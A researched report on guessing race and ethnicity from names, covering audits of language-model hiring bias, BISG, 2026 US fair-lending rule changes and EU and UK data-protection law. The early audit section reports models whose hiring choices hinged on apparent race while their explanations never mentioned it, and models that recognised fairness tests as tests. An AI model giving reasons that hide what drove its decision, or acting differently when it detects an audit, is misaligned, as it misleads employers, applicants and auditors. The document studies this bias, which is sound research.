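Employers often try to prevent bias by telling a language model to ignore race. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested this approach in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave models real résumés from people in information technology, with the names changed to suggest a different race or gender, and tried four warnings against discrimination. With a simple prompt, the warnings kept the gap in interview rates between groups close to zero.

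They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, one model's gap between Black and White candidates grew from 2 to 11 percentage points, even with the warnings still in place. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Wherever a clear gap appeared, the models favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

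The gap stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks removed the phrases in Meta's description about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have encouraged the models to favour minority candidates. The gap disappeared when they asked the models to explain their reasoning before answering, but it returned when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the candidate's apparent race or gender. None of the model's explanations mentioned race or gender, so an employer reading them would have seen only ordinary-sounding reasons for hiring or rejecting someone.

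Removing names would not fully solve this. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from some résumés and added membership of a university alumni group. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

Changing the model's internal calculations worked better. Karvonen and Marks compared a model's average internal activity on text associated with Black people with its average on text associated with White people, and used the difference as a direction representing race. Whenever the model read a résumé, they shifted its activity to the midpoint along that direction, and they did the same for gender. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points, including those caused by university names, but one model lost 3.7 points on a general knowledge test. The method also requires access to the model's internal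 workings, which an employer using a commercial chatbot usually doesn't have.

### Why the audits disagree

The direction of bias varies partly because of how models are trained. Developers first train a model on large amounts of text, then train it further to follow instructions and human preferences. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, compared ten pairs of models before and after this second stage, which made the advantage for Black candidates about five times as large. Overall, the fully trained models selected Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical White ones, and selected disabled candidates 6% less often. But the profiles stated each candidate's race, so the study doesn't show how strongly the models would have reacted to a name alone.

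Other audits have found little or no racial bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five recent models job applications, loan applications, and notes on emergency patients, using 12 profiles in each field and 40 different names on each profile. Each model rated the profiles from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions on them, and ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a clear difference after correction for the number of tests. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the results ruled out an average gap between Black and White names of much more than half a point in either direction.

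Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models can recognise an obvious test. Models always gave equal ranks to four applications that were identical except for names from different racial groups. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference, because they also tied applications that differed only in a hobby. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on applications of varying quality, which the models seldom described as a test.

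Their prompts were short and didn't describe a company, so the results don't rule out the kind of bias that Karvonen and Marks found. Models also ranked the first applicant on the list slightly higher than the others. This effect was at least as large as any racial difference in the rankings, but the comparison was too imprecise to show that it was larger.

The type of question can also change the result. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) used 3,000 made-up appeals to test how models share out charitable aid. According to Vohra and Ravikiran, models favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find the same reversal when they tested for it in hiring, lending and emergency care.

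Results for salary estimates are also mixed. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. They asked five mostly older models to act as recruiters and estimate a salary. In one set of tests, GPT-3.5's estimates differed clearly in 19 of 30 comparisons between ethnic groups, while Llama's differed clearly in none. On average, the Asian versions ranked highest and the White and Native American versions lowest.

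It's hard to say how much of this came from the names, because the versions for different groups also listed different memberships and, in some cases, languages. The models identified only 8% of the White versions as White and labelled most of the rest as unclear. They may have been responding to signs that an applicant belonged to a minority rather than to the specific group.

Models have also given less favourable advice when a name was associated with women or racial minorities, according to a 2024 study by Salinas and colleagues, cited by Keita and colleagues. Most of the recent hiring tests found the opposite pattern, so a model that passes a hiring audit could still treat people differently when they ask for advice.

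All these audits used made-up applications or altered versions of existing ones. They show how models can react to names, but they do not identify anyone who lost a job as a result.

### Why one bad guess can cost so much

Software can apply the same guess to far more people than an agent working by hand, and it is becoming cheaper to use. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) tested JEV, a model designed to make decisions, on job applications. JEV was up to 33 times as fast as leading general-purpose models and cost as little as 1/67 as much. It also showed small biases in response to names, although the test used only two names per group.

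Many employers may also rely on the same model. Suppose a screening tool wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants because of their names. If ten employers used unrelated tools with that error rate, the chance of all ten rejecting the same person would be about one in ten trillion. If all ten used the same tool in the same way, that chance could be as high as one in 20. Wang and colleagues warn that this could spread a bias across the labour market, whereas discrimination by human employers is concentrated in a minority of firms. The risk probably lies between these extremes, because Karvonen and Marks found that a model's bias can change with the employer's prompt.

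Gao and colleagues report that nearly all Fortune 500 companies use Workday's screening software. In June 2026, a federal judge allowed class-action claims that the software had discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The judge did not decide whether the claims were true, and an unequal outcome alone would not show that the software had reacted to names.

People often don't know that their name has counted against them. Someone whose booking Pontins refused could not see the company's intranet, and The Independent quotes the head of the EHRC as saying a whistleblower helped the investigation. A reporter in Arizona discovered Motel 6's practice. Job applicants can't see what would have happened if they had applied under another name. Gao and colleagues could measure a two-point gap only by comparing thousands of pairs.

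Even people who suspect that a guess from their name was used against them may have no label to correct. A customer can ask a company to change a wrong racial label in its records, but a hiring model may never produce one. The employer then has only the rejection and perhaps a plausible explanation for it. Some harm is also hard to repair. Motel 6's settlement paid guests for what they had gone through, but it could not reverse a deportation.

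### When the guess is right

Better predictions would prevent some of this harm and increase the rest. Suppose 10,000 people call a holiday company that wants to turn away Travellers, and 100 of them are Travellers. The company could use a crude surname list, a better prediction tool or one that never makes mistakes:

| | Surname list | Better tool | Perfect tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travellers refused | 60 | 90 | 100 |
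| Other people refused | 500 | 50 | 0 |
| Callers classified correctly | 94.6% | 99.4% | 100% |

The surname list classifies nearly 95% of callers correctly, but about nine in ten of the people turned away because of it are not Travellers. With the better tool, most of these people are no longer turned away, but 30 more Travellers are. With the perfect tool, every Traveller who calls is turned away.

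Pontins harmed customers even when it guessed their ethnicity correctly. People who had been refused bookings told the regulator that the experience was "painful" and made them feel "dehumanised". Correcting the list by removing surnames such as Murphy would not have helped Travellers, whom the company had identified correctly.

The same problem would arise if immigration agents used software instead of picking out names by hand. One of Inoshita's methods chose the right nationality out of 99 for about 82% of names. A more accurate tool might lead agents to question fewer people whose names only look Latin American. It would also help them find more people who do have Latin American family backgrounds, including citizens and legal residents.

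In hiring, a model responds to the race a name suggests, even if the applicant is of a different race. If it favours Black-sounding names, it may choose a White applicant named Washington over an equally qualified Black applicant named Emily. More accurate guesses about race could reverse that result, but the model would still be choosing by race.

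## What does US law allow?

A lender that charges a customer more because her surname sounds Black commits disparate treatment, even if she is White. The violation is acting on race, so a mistaken guess is generally no defence, although some trial courts have dismissed job discrimination claims from people whose employers had mistaken their race. The law generally allows a lender to run BISG on all its loans to see whether Black customers pay more, because doing so treats no customer differently.

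Federal policy long encouraged such checks. In 1996 Congress added incentives for lenders to test themselves and correct any problems they find, according to a comment summarised in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). Regulators also used BISG in their own cases, including the one against Ally. Checking is still lawful, but lenders now have less reason to do it because federal agencies no longer treat an unjustified racial gap by itself as a violation of credit law.

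### Four areas of law

- **Credit:** The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate against applicants "on the basis of" race in any part of a credit transaction.
- **Housing:** The Fair Housing Act forbids people to refuse to sell or rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" one, because of race, and it also covers mortgages.
- **Jobs:** Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race or to adversely affect a worker's status because of race.
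- **Insurance:** States do most of the regulating, and they generally forbid "unfair discrimination", which they define in different ways.

All four areas cover disparate treatment. The dispute is about disparate impact, and much of it turns on small differences in wording.

### The 2026 credit rule

From 1977, Regulation B, the federal rules that implement ECOA, said that Congress had intended an "effects test". Under this disparate-impact rule, a lender could defend a policy only by showing a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB deleted the effects-test language and wrote that ECOA provides for no such test. It adopted its proposal unchanged after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The new rule took effect on July 21.

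The CFPB relies mainly on ECOA's text. In a 2015 housing case, *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court said that discrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions and not just to people's motives, if that reading fits the law's purpose. The phrases "otherwise make unavailable" in the housing law and "otherwise adversely affect" in the employment law meet that test. ECOA has no similar phrase. The old regulation relied instead on congressional committee reports, including one from 1976 that said courts and agencies "are free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The CFPB says that such reports can't make up for the missing language in the statute.

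Opponents have several replies. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that "on the basis of" refers to effects, because the Supreme Court used those words in *Griggs*, the 1971 case that established disparate-impact liability in employment. Congress passed ECOA three years later. The CFPB answers that *Griggs* used "on the basis of" and "because of" interchangeably.

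The housing law gives opponents a better argument. Its section on mortgages and similar transactions forbids businesses to "discriminate" because of race and, like ECOA, contains no phrase about effects, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the section covers disparate impact. The CFPB replies that the section exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race. An appraiser who considers only such factors isn't treating anyone differently by race, so the exemption would be pointless unless the section covered disparate impact. ECOA's exemptions, by contrast, permit conduct that could otherwise be disparate treatment, such as asking about age or marital status in some circumstances.

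The dispute also involves ECOA's section on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional. Opponents say this implies that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB says the wording could refer to degrees of intent, such as deliberate and reckless conduct.

Past practice somewhat favours the opponents. Eight federal bodies, including the Justice Department, agreed in 1994 that ECOA covers disparate impact, and Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the law to intentional discrimination. Two appeals courts have held the same, though the Supreme Court vacated one of those decisions on other grounds, and two more assumed it without deciding. The CFPB points out that none of these courts closely analysed the text, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

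The CFPB also argues that fear of liability could push lenders to consider race when they design policies, or to drop new policies that might expand credit. Opponents noted that the bureau gave no examples of lenders balancing their decisions by race, and warned that intent is especially hard to prove when software makes the decisions.

### What the rule means for testing

Some lenders that supported the change asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still use "proxy analysis", which includes BISG, to study their applicants. The CFPB declined, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority to interpret other laws. The rule therefore doesn't ban BISG, but lenders have no assurance from it that they can use BISG safely.

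The rule still forbids lenders from deliberately using a neutral factor as a stand-in for race. A bank would break the law if it rejected applicants with certain postcodes or surnames to avoid Black customers. The CFPB left the courts to decide whether a statistical gap alone can support a claim of intentional discrimination.

A lender that finds a gap and leaves its policy unchanged has not necessarily discriminated on purpose. The Supreme Court held in *Feeney* (1979) that decision-makers act with discriminatory intent when they choose a policy because of its harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. But a lender that runs BISG may still create evidence that an opponent could use in court. Congress created a legal protection in 1996 for tests that produce new information, such as sending pairs of testers to a branch, but it generally doesn't cover a statistical analysis of existing loan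 files.

One commenter predicted little effect on banks' compliance programmes, because states and private plaintiffs could still bring disparate-impact claims. But two firms that test lenders' decisions for bias, BLDS and SolasAI, joined the National Fair Housing Alliance in suing the CFPB and said they had already lost work. The firms have an interest in the outcome, and their claim doesn't show how many lenders have stopped testing.

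### The lawsuits

The alliance, the two firms and another nonprofit sued in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026. They dispute the CFPB's reading of the law and say the agency failed to weigh the costs properly, allowed only 32 days for comments and acted under a director with no lawful authority to serve. They did not ask the judge to block the rule during the case. The two sides will file arguments until January 12, 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026).

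The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second suit on October 29, 2026, in federal court in Massachusetts. They challenge the rule for ending the effects test, narrowing the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, and restricting lending programmes for disadvantaged groups (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

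The courts don't have to accept the CFPB's interpretation, because under *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges decide for themselves what a statute means. It would also limit a future CFPB that wanted to bring the effects test back. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the losing side to appeal and says the Supreme Court may well side with the current CFPB.

### The FTC's attack on BISG

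In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, voted 2–0 to stop bringing any disparate-impact claims. It had previously brought them against car dealers. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* interprets ECOA much as the CFPB does. It also says that the commission's general power to stop "unfair" business practices does not cover discrimination, because the law granting that power names no protected groups.

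The statement goes further than the CFPB's rule by directly criticising BISG as a "dodgy" method. It says an agency using BISG infers a racial gap from names and addresses, then infers discrimination from that gap.

The first of these inferences can be wrong. In the grant example, three methods gave gaps of 7, 12 and 20 points from the same records. But the FTC cites BISG's "high error rates for racial minorities" to support its criticism, and those rates mostly describe errors in labeling individuals. Such errors can make a real gap look smaller or larger, so they don't show that agencies have generally accused lenders of gaps that didn't exist.

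Even an agency that knew everyone's race, and so didn't need BISG, would have to make the second inference and work out why a gap existed. The FTC also calls two common statistical tools suspect, though both can be used with self-identified race. One is the four-fifths rule, which flags a group whose selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's. The other is Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. Replacing BISG with accurate records would therefore not satisfy the commission.

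In an April 2025 executive order, President Trump told agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as possible. The FDIC removed the theory from its examination manual that August, according to OBA's *Disparate impact deleted from FDIC exam manual* (2025). Hinshaw's *The CFPB’s Proposed Disparate Impact Amendments to Regulation B* recounts that the CFPB has since closed the parts of its investigations that relied on disparate impact and ended the orders that relied on it. The FTC later agreed to ease some obligations it had imposed on two car dealership groups, Napleton and Passport, and on a person formerly associated with a third.

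### What claims remain

If a bank's BISG analysis suggests that Black customers pay more than similar White customers for mortgages and car loans, the mortgage customers could still bring a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act. In January 2026 the housing department proposed to repeal its regulation on such claims, but NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) explains that the claims rest on the statute and the 2015 Supreme Court decision.

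The car loan customers would have a harder time, because the housing law doesn't cover them. They could sue under ECOA, but they would have to persuade the court to reject the CFPB's interpretation or prove that the bank discriminated on purpose. Two older civil rights laws, Sections 1981 and 1982, also require proof of intent.

State law may be a better option for them. NCLC, a consumer law group, lists credit discrimination statutes in every state except Mississippi, though not all of them cover disparate impact. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that unequal effects may violate state law, and Maryland strengthened its housing law in May 2026. A national lender may therefore need to test its loans for unequal effects in some states even if federal examiners never ask for the results.

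Employment law is moving in the same direction, but Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's rules on disparate impact were unconstitutional. It objected partly because the rules don't limit liability to cases where unequal effects strongly suggest intentional discrimination (quoted in Religion Clause, *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional*, 2026). Under such a limit, statistics could still be evidence of intent.

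The opinion does not change the statute or bind the courts, and workers can still sue, as AGG's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate-Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* (2026) points out. The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw guidelines that help employers check their hiring for unintended discrimination, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

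### Colorado's approach to insurers

Colorado has taken the opposite course in insurance. A 2021 state law forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, or algorithms that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, and directs the insurance commissioner to write rules on how insurers must test for this. Insurers usually don't know their customers' race, so under the state's 2023 draft testing rule, life insurers were to estimate it with BIFSG.

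Under the draft, an insurer would estimate its applicants' race from their names and addresses. It would then use regression to compare approval rates and premiums between groups, controlling for a few accepted factors, such as age and tobacco use. If a gap was statistically significant and larger than a set minimum, the insurer would have to investigate whether its outside data had contributed to it.

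Both conditions are useful. If an insurer has 100,000 applicants in each of two groups and approves about 80% of each group, a gap of half a percentage point is unlikely to be due to chance but may be too small to justify rebuilding a model. With only 100 applicants in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of five points.

However, a fixed minimum works only if the estimated gap is close to the true one. Labels can shrink the estimated gap by a quarter even when the tool is fairly accurate, as in the earlier Florida example, so an insurer could pass a test it should have failed. Regression on race probabilities can overestimate the gap and flag an insurer whose true gap is below the minimum. A regulator therefore has to specify how insurers should use the probabilities, as well as which tool should produce them.

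Under Colorado's approach, insurers estimate race to check their decisions, but the estimates don't entitle them to charge anyone a different premium.

### Evidence in voting cases

Courts have also accepted BISG as evidence. In *Clerveaux v. East Ramapo Central School District* (2021), a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that a New York school district's election system violated Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters' influence. Everyone in the district voted for every school board seat, so white voters, many of them from Orthodox Jewish communities that used private schools, could outvote the Black and Latino families whose children were most of the public schools' pupils.

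The plaintiffs had to show that Black and Latino voters tended to support the same candidates and that White voters usually defeated them. Their expert applied BISG to the names and addresses of people who had voted, then used ecological inference to estimate how each group had voted. The district's expert relied on census figures for adult citizens, which was a serious weakness in a school board election with low turnout.

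The district argued that BISG was not reliable enough, but the appeals court held that the trial judge was entitled to rely on it. Other BISG estimates may still be unsound, and judges don't have to accept them. An opponent can still question whether the probabilities suit the local population. This matters in a place like East Ramapo, where surnames and neighbourhoods may be related in ways that national tables don't reflect.

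The value of this evidence also depends on what plaintiffs have to prove. The reach of Section 2 was at issue in *Louisiana v. Callais*, a Supreme Court case about whether Louisiana could deliberately create a second mostly Black congressional district. A stricter legal test could make BISG's results less useful, because BISG can help show that groups vote differently but not why they do.

Suppose 90% of Black voters and 20% of White voters support the same candidate. If a court asks whether party loyalty explains the difference, an expert has to compare voters of the same party. Among Democrats, the figures might be 95% and 85%, which would shrink the gap from 70 points to 10. This comparison requires separate estimates for smaller groups, such as White Democrats, and those estimates are less certain.

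Plaintiffs in districting cases usually also have to show that a minority group is large enough to form a majority in a district. They rely on census counts for this, so the proposal to drop race from the 2030 census would hurt their cases even if BISG still worked.

### May a firm correct a gap it has found?

The clearest case of disparate treatment is a rule that treats people differently according to their estimated race. A bank would be committing it if it lowered its credit score cut-off for everyone with at least a 50% chance of being Black. Since 1991, Title VII has explicitly forbidden employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race.

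It is less clear whether a firm may use group estimates to choose a single model for everyone. Suppose a bank has 10,000 applicants, 7,500 of them White and 2,500 Black. It can choose between two models that predict defaults equally well, neither of which uses race:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 4,800 (64%) | 4,650 (62%) |
| Black applicants approved | 1,200 (48%) | 1,350 (54%) |
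| Total approved | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Gap | 16 points | 8 points |

Supporters of such a choice say that Model B discriminates against nobody, because it applies the same standard to every applicant, and that no applicant has a right to be assessed with Model A. Under the old Regulation B, a lender with a good business reason for using Model A could still be liable if a less harmful model would serve as well, so lenders had a reason to look for models like B.

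Opponents reply that the bank chose Model B because of race. The FTC quotes Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote that disparate-impact law can put "a racial thumb on the scales". The CFPB says the law pushes lenders to change their decisions because of racial outcomes, and it fears this may violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Some of the CFPB's critics say credit isn't a competition for a fixed number of places. That is a good answer if a better model lets the bank safely approve more people, but here at least 150 White applicants who would have received a loan under Model A are denied one under Model B.

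Both sides can find support in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the 2009 case in which Scalia wrote those words. New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because White candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But it also said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity.

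A lender has a stronger case if it chooses a new model before using it than if it reverses loan decisions afterwards, because the early choice looks more like designing a test than throwing out the results. This is especially so if the lender can show that the new model is at least as accurate. However, *Ricci* was about employment and did not involve algorithms or estimated race.

The CFPB's new rule makes the choice riskier. If ECOA doesn't cover disparate impact, a lender can't justify changing its car loan model as necessary to avoid liability under that law, although it might still point to state law. A BISG estimate could also be weaker evidence of a legal problem than a gap measured with self-identified race, because the opponent can dispute the size of the gap.

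Firms that sell AI systems may face a related risk under a policy the FTC proposed in July 2026, which would treat "ideologically motivated distortions" in AI output as deceptive. Free Press, an advocacy group that opposes the proposal, warns in *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* that the policy could apply to models that developers have adjusted to correct for bias.

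### May a lender direct help by race?

ECOA has an exception for special purpose credit programmes, which offer loans to people who might otherwise be refused or pay more. Until July 2026, a for-profit lender could limit such a programme to one racial group under certain conditions and ask applicants whether they qualified. The lender therefore didn't need BISG to decide who was eligible, though it could have used BISG to find customers who might want to apply.

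The new rule forbids for-profit lenders to use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who can join these credit programmes. According to NCLC, the exceptions for nonprofit programmes and those expressly authorised by law have not changed. In June the CFPB also withdrew its 2020 advice on setting up the programmes (Law360, *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*). In August seven federal agencies rescinded guidance that encouraged the programmes (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*).

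The National Fair Housing Alliance argues that the CFPB has in effect abolished an option that Congress gave to for-profit lenders. But the statute requires these lenders' programmes to meet the CFPB's standards, so the courts will have to decide whether the power to set standards includes the power to exclude race altogether.

Lenders can still help people with low incomes or short credit histories, and then use BISG to see which groups benefited. But their reason for choosing a criterion matters, because the new CFPB rule covers neutral factors that lenders use as stand-ins for race with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people. A lender could break the law by cutting interest rates in certain neighbourhoods because BISG showed many Black customers there. It would have a much better defence if it chose the same neighbourhoods for their low incomes.

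The law gives lenders more freedom to target advertising at a group than to target loan terms. Under the new rule, encouraging one group to apply does not in itself count as illegally discouraging people outside it. This could protect a bank that advertises in mostly Black neighbourhoods, at least from a claim of illegal discouragement. NCLC warns that the rule could equally protect a bank that shows its best offers mainly to White customers.

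## What does the law allow in Europe and Britain?

A name is ordinary personal data, but a guess at ethnicity drawn from it can be *special category data*, the European legal term for sensitive personal data, including data revealing racial or ethnic origin. A British employer therefore needs no special legal reason to keep the surname Patel on its payroll, but it does need one to add a column headed "probable ethnicity" and have software fill in "Indian". The same rule applies whether a company wants to discriminate or to find out if it already does.

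### From a name to sensitive data

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits processing data "revealing racial or ethnic origin", along with data on religion, health, sexual orientation and several other subjects. "Processing" covers almost anything an organisation can do with data, including calculating, storing and deleting it. This is allowed only if an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent, a substantial public interest set out in law, or research and statistics with legal safeguards. Britain kept the regulation when it left the EU and now has its own version.

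A reader can often infer a person's ethnicity from a surname that doesn't state it. The CJEU, the EU's highest court, ruled on a similar problem in August 2022, in Case C-184/20. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. The declarations named each official's spouse or partner, so a reader could deduce the official's sexual orientation.

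The court held that publishing such details counts as processing special category data. It read Article 9 as also covering data that reveal something sensitive only after "an intellectual operation involving deduction or cross-referencing", because it thought a narrower reading would undermine the protection of private life.

The argument is at least as strong for ethnicity. Article 9 refers to data "concerning" sexual orientation but data "revealing" ethnic origin. The court read "concerning" broadly, even though it accepted that the word seems to suggest a more direct link. "Revealing" naturally describes deductions such as guessing ethnicity from a name.

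Read literally, the ruling could cover every list of names, since the surname Patel or Murphy on a payroll may also reveal ethnic origin indirectly. The court did not discuss that problem, and its later decisions make the ruling harder to limit. In a 2023 case about Meta, it said the prohibition applies whether or not a company aims to learn anything sensitive, and whether or not the information is correct. In 2024 it treated orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, even though a customer might have been buying for someone else. A company that calculates a 70% chance that a customer is Black is therefore unlikely to avoid Article 9 by arguing that the estimate might be wrong.

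### The British test

British courts don't have to follow the 2022 ruling, which came after Brexit (Panopticon, *Lawful processing conditions and special category data in the CJEU*, 2022). Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, looks at what the organisation intends. Its *What is special category data?* accepts that people can often infer ethnicity from a name, but says an organisation needs no special condition "just to hold these names or images on a customer database". The organisation does need one if it intends to infer someone's ethnicity, or to treat them differently because of such an inference, however confident it is in the result.

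The ICO's earlier guidance gave more weight to how certain an inference was. As Inside Privacy's *UK ICO publishes new guidance on special category data* explained, Article 9 covered an inference made with "a reasonable degree of certainty" but not an "educated guess". Under that test, a name like Garcia might have counted as sensitive while Williams did not. But anyone who processed data in order to infer ethnicity had to comply with Article 9, however uncertain the inference. The ICO dropped certainty as a factor in April 2024 and said its underlying position was the same.

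An employer's most likely uses of names come out as follows under the current test:

| What the employer does | Special category data? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps surnames on the payroll to pay staff | No | It infers nothing about ethnicity |
| Adds a "probable ethnicity" column | Yes | It intends to infer ethnicity |
| Calculates race probabilities, reports an average pay gap, then deletes them | Yes, until it deletes them | It still made an inference about each person |
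| Invites only staff with Indian-sounding surnames to a Diwali party | Yes | It treats people differently because of an inference |
| Publishes a staff list | Usually not | It infers nothing, but it should consider what readers might infer |

Every entry in the "probable ethnicity" column counts, including "White British" and incorrect entries. The ICO adds that if the employer uses the column to decide how to deal with people, it must also avoid relying on inaccurate data. Pontins' list of Irish surnames would meet the second part of the test, because staff refused bookings based on a guess.

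The test fits language models less well. Suppose a screening model marks down an applicant because of their name, although the employer never meant to infer anyone's ethnicity. The employer might truthfully deny both kinds of intention. The applicant could still have a claim under discrimination law, but might find it hard to show that the employer had processed special category data.

### An exception for checking equality

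An employer that wants to compare pay across ethnic groups needs an exception to Article 9. The exception for consent is rarely useful for name-based inference, because an employer that can ask all its staff for permission to infer their ethnicity can ask them for their ethnicity instead.

Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations process data on ethnic origin when this is necessary to monitor equality of opportunity or treatment between groups. This permission does not cover processing for decisions about a particular person, or processing likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress. People can also opt out in writing.

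The employer could therefore use its column to check whether Asian staff earn less than White staff in similar jobs, but it could not rely on the same exception to decide who gets a pay rise. It would also have to explain why it needed to guess, which would be difficult if most staff had already answered an ethnicity question.

### The AI Act's ban covers faces, not names

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use and bans some outright. One ban covers systems that sort people "based on their biometric data to deduce or infer their race", as quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The ban also covers inferences about politics, religion and sexual orientation.

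According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the current definition of biometric data covers data, such as facial images, that come from the technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. A name is not one of those characteristics, so the ban doesn't apply to it.

Two tools that produce the same label can therefore fall under different rules. A bank could break the ban by using software to sort customers by race from their photographs, but not by using their names. The AI Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, but a bank could hardly claim that exemption for routine checks on its customers.

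The bank that used names would still have to comply with the GDPR, which the AI Act leaves in force apart from specific exceptions. European discrimination law would also apply to anything the bank did with the labels.

### Using sensitive data to test AI for bias

Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally let only the providers, or developers, of high-risk systems process special category data to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include many tools for screening job applicants and scoring borrowers.

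The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, replaced Article 10(5) with a broader Article 4a. The new article also covers *deployers* (organisations that use an AI system) and systems and models that are not high-risk. The official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that deployers can also cause bias, which can arise in tools such as those that assess applications for public permits. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model can now use this legal basis, previously available only to the developer, to test the model on its own customers.

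The organisation has to meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias.
- It limits the re-use of the sensitive data and protects them with up-to-date security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people can see them.
- It does not send them to other parties or let other parties see them.
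- It deletes them once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- It records why it strictly needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

The organisations that the Omnibus added must meet a further condition, that the bias they are looking for is likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Article 4a does not require them to look for such bias.

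The European Commission had proposed a looser test that required the processing only to be necessary, but legislators restored the word "strictly", according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). EU data protection bodies had recommended restoring it in a January 2026 opinion, which the National Law Review summarised. In July, a separate proposal to amend the GDPR still had to go through the legislative process, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) noted.

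Article 4a does not mention guesses from names, so a company that wanted to use them would have to apply the general conditions. Sending customers' names to an outside chatbot and asking for their ethnicity would probably break the rule against giving other parties access to the data. A small language model on the company's own computers would avoid that problem. The company could then replace the names with codes and delete the race probabilities after the test.

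Strict necessity would be harder to show, because estimates from names can understate or exaggerate a gap and so may not reliably detect bias. If the company could get a better answer by asking a few thousand customers about their ethnicity, it would struggle to justify guessing everyone's.

Article 4a also applies only to bias in AI. A European lender that let car dealers set mark-ups, as Ally did, could not rely on it to check the mark-ups for an ethnic gap and would have to find another exception.

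### France permits names but not race

French researchers face a constitutional limit as well as the GDPR. In 2007, parliament passed an immigration bill with an article about research on discrimination, integration and the diversity of people's origins. The article would have let researchers record ethnic or racial origin with permission from the data protection regulator, CNIL, instead of each person's consent. Members of parliament challenged the bill, and the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, struck down the article on November 15.

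The formal reason was that the article had too little to do with the rest of the bill. But the court added that such studies may use "objective data" but "cannot be based on ethnicity or race", as translated in *Race judicata* (Möschel, 2009). The court relied on Article 1 of the constitution, which promises equality before the law "without distinction of origin, race or religion".

The court's official commentary listed names, geographic origin and previous nationality as examples of objective data. It also allowed some subjective data, such as people's answers about where they feel they belong. A French researcher can therefore apparently compare job applicants by surname, but risks violating the ruling by sorting the same surnames into races. Möschel calls the distinction very problematic and says the ruling made it much harder to assess discrimination against France's visible minorities.

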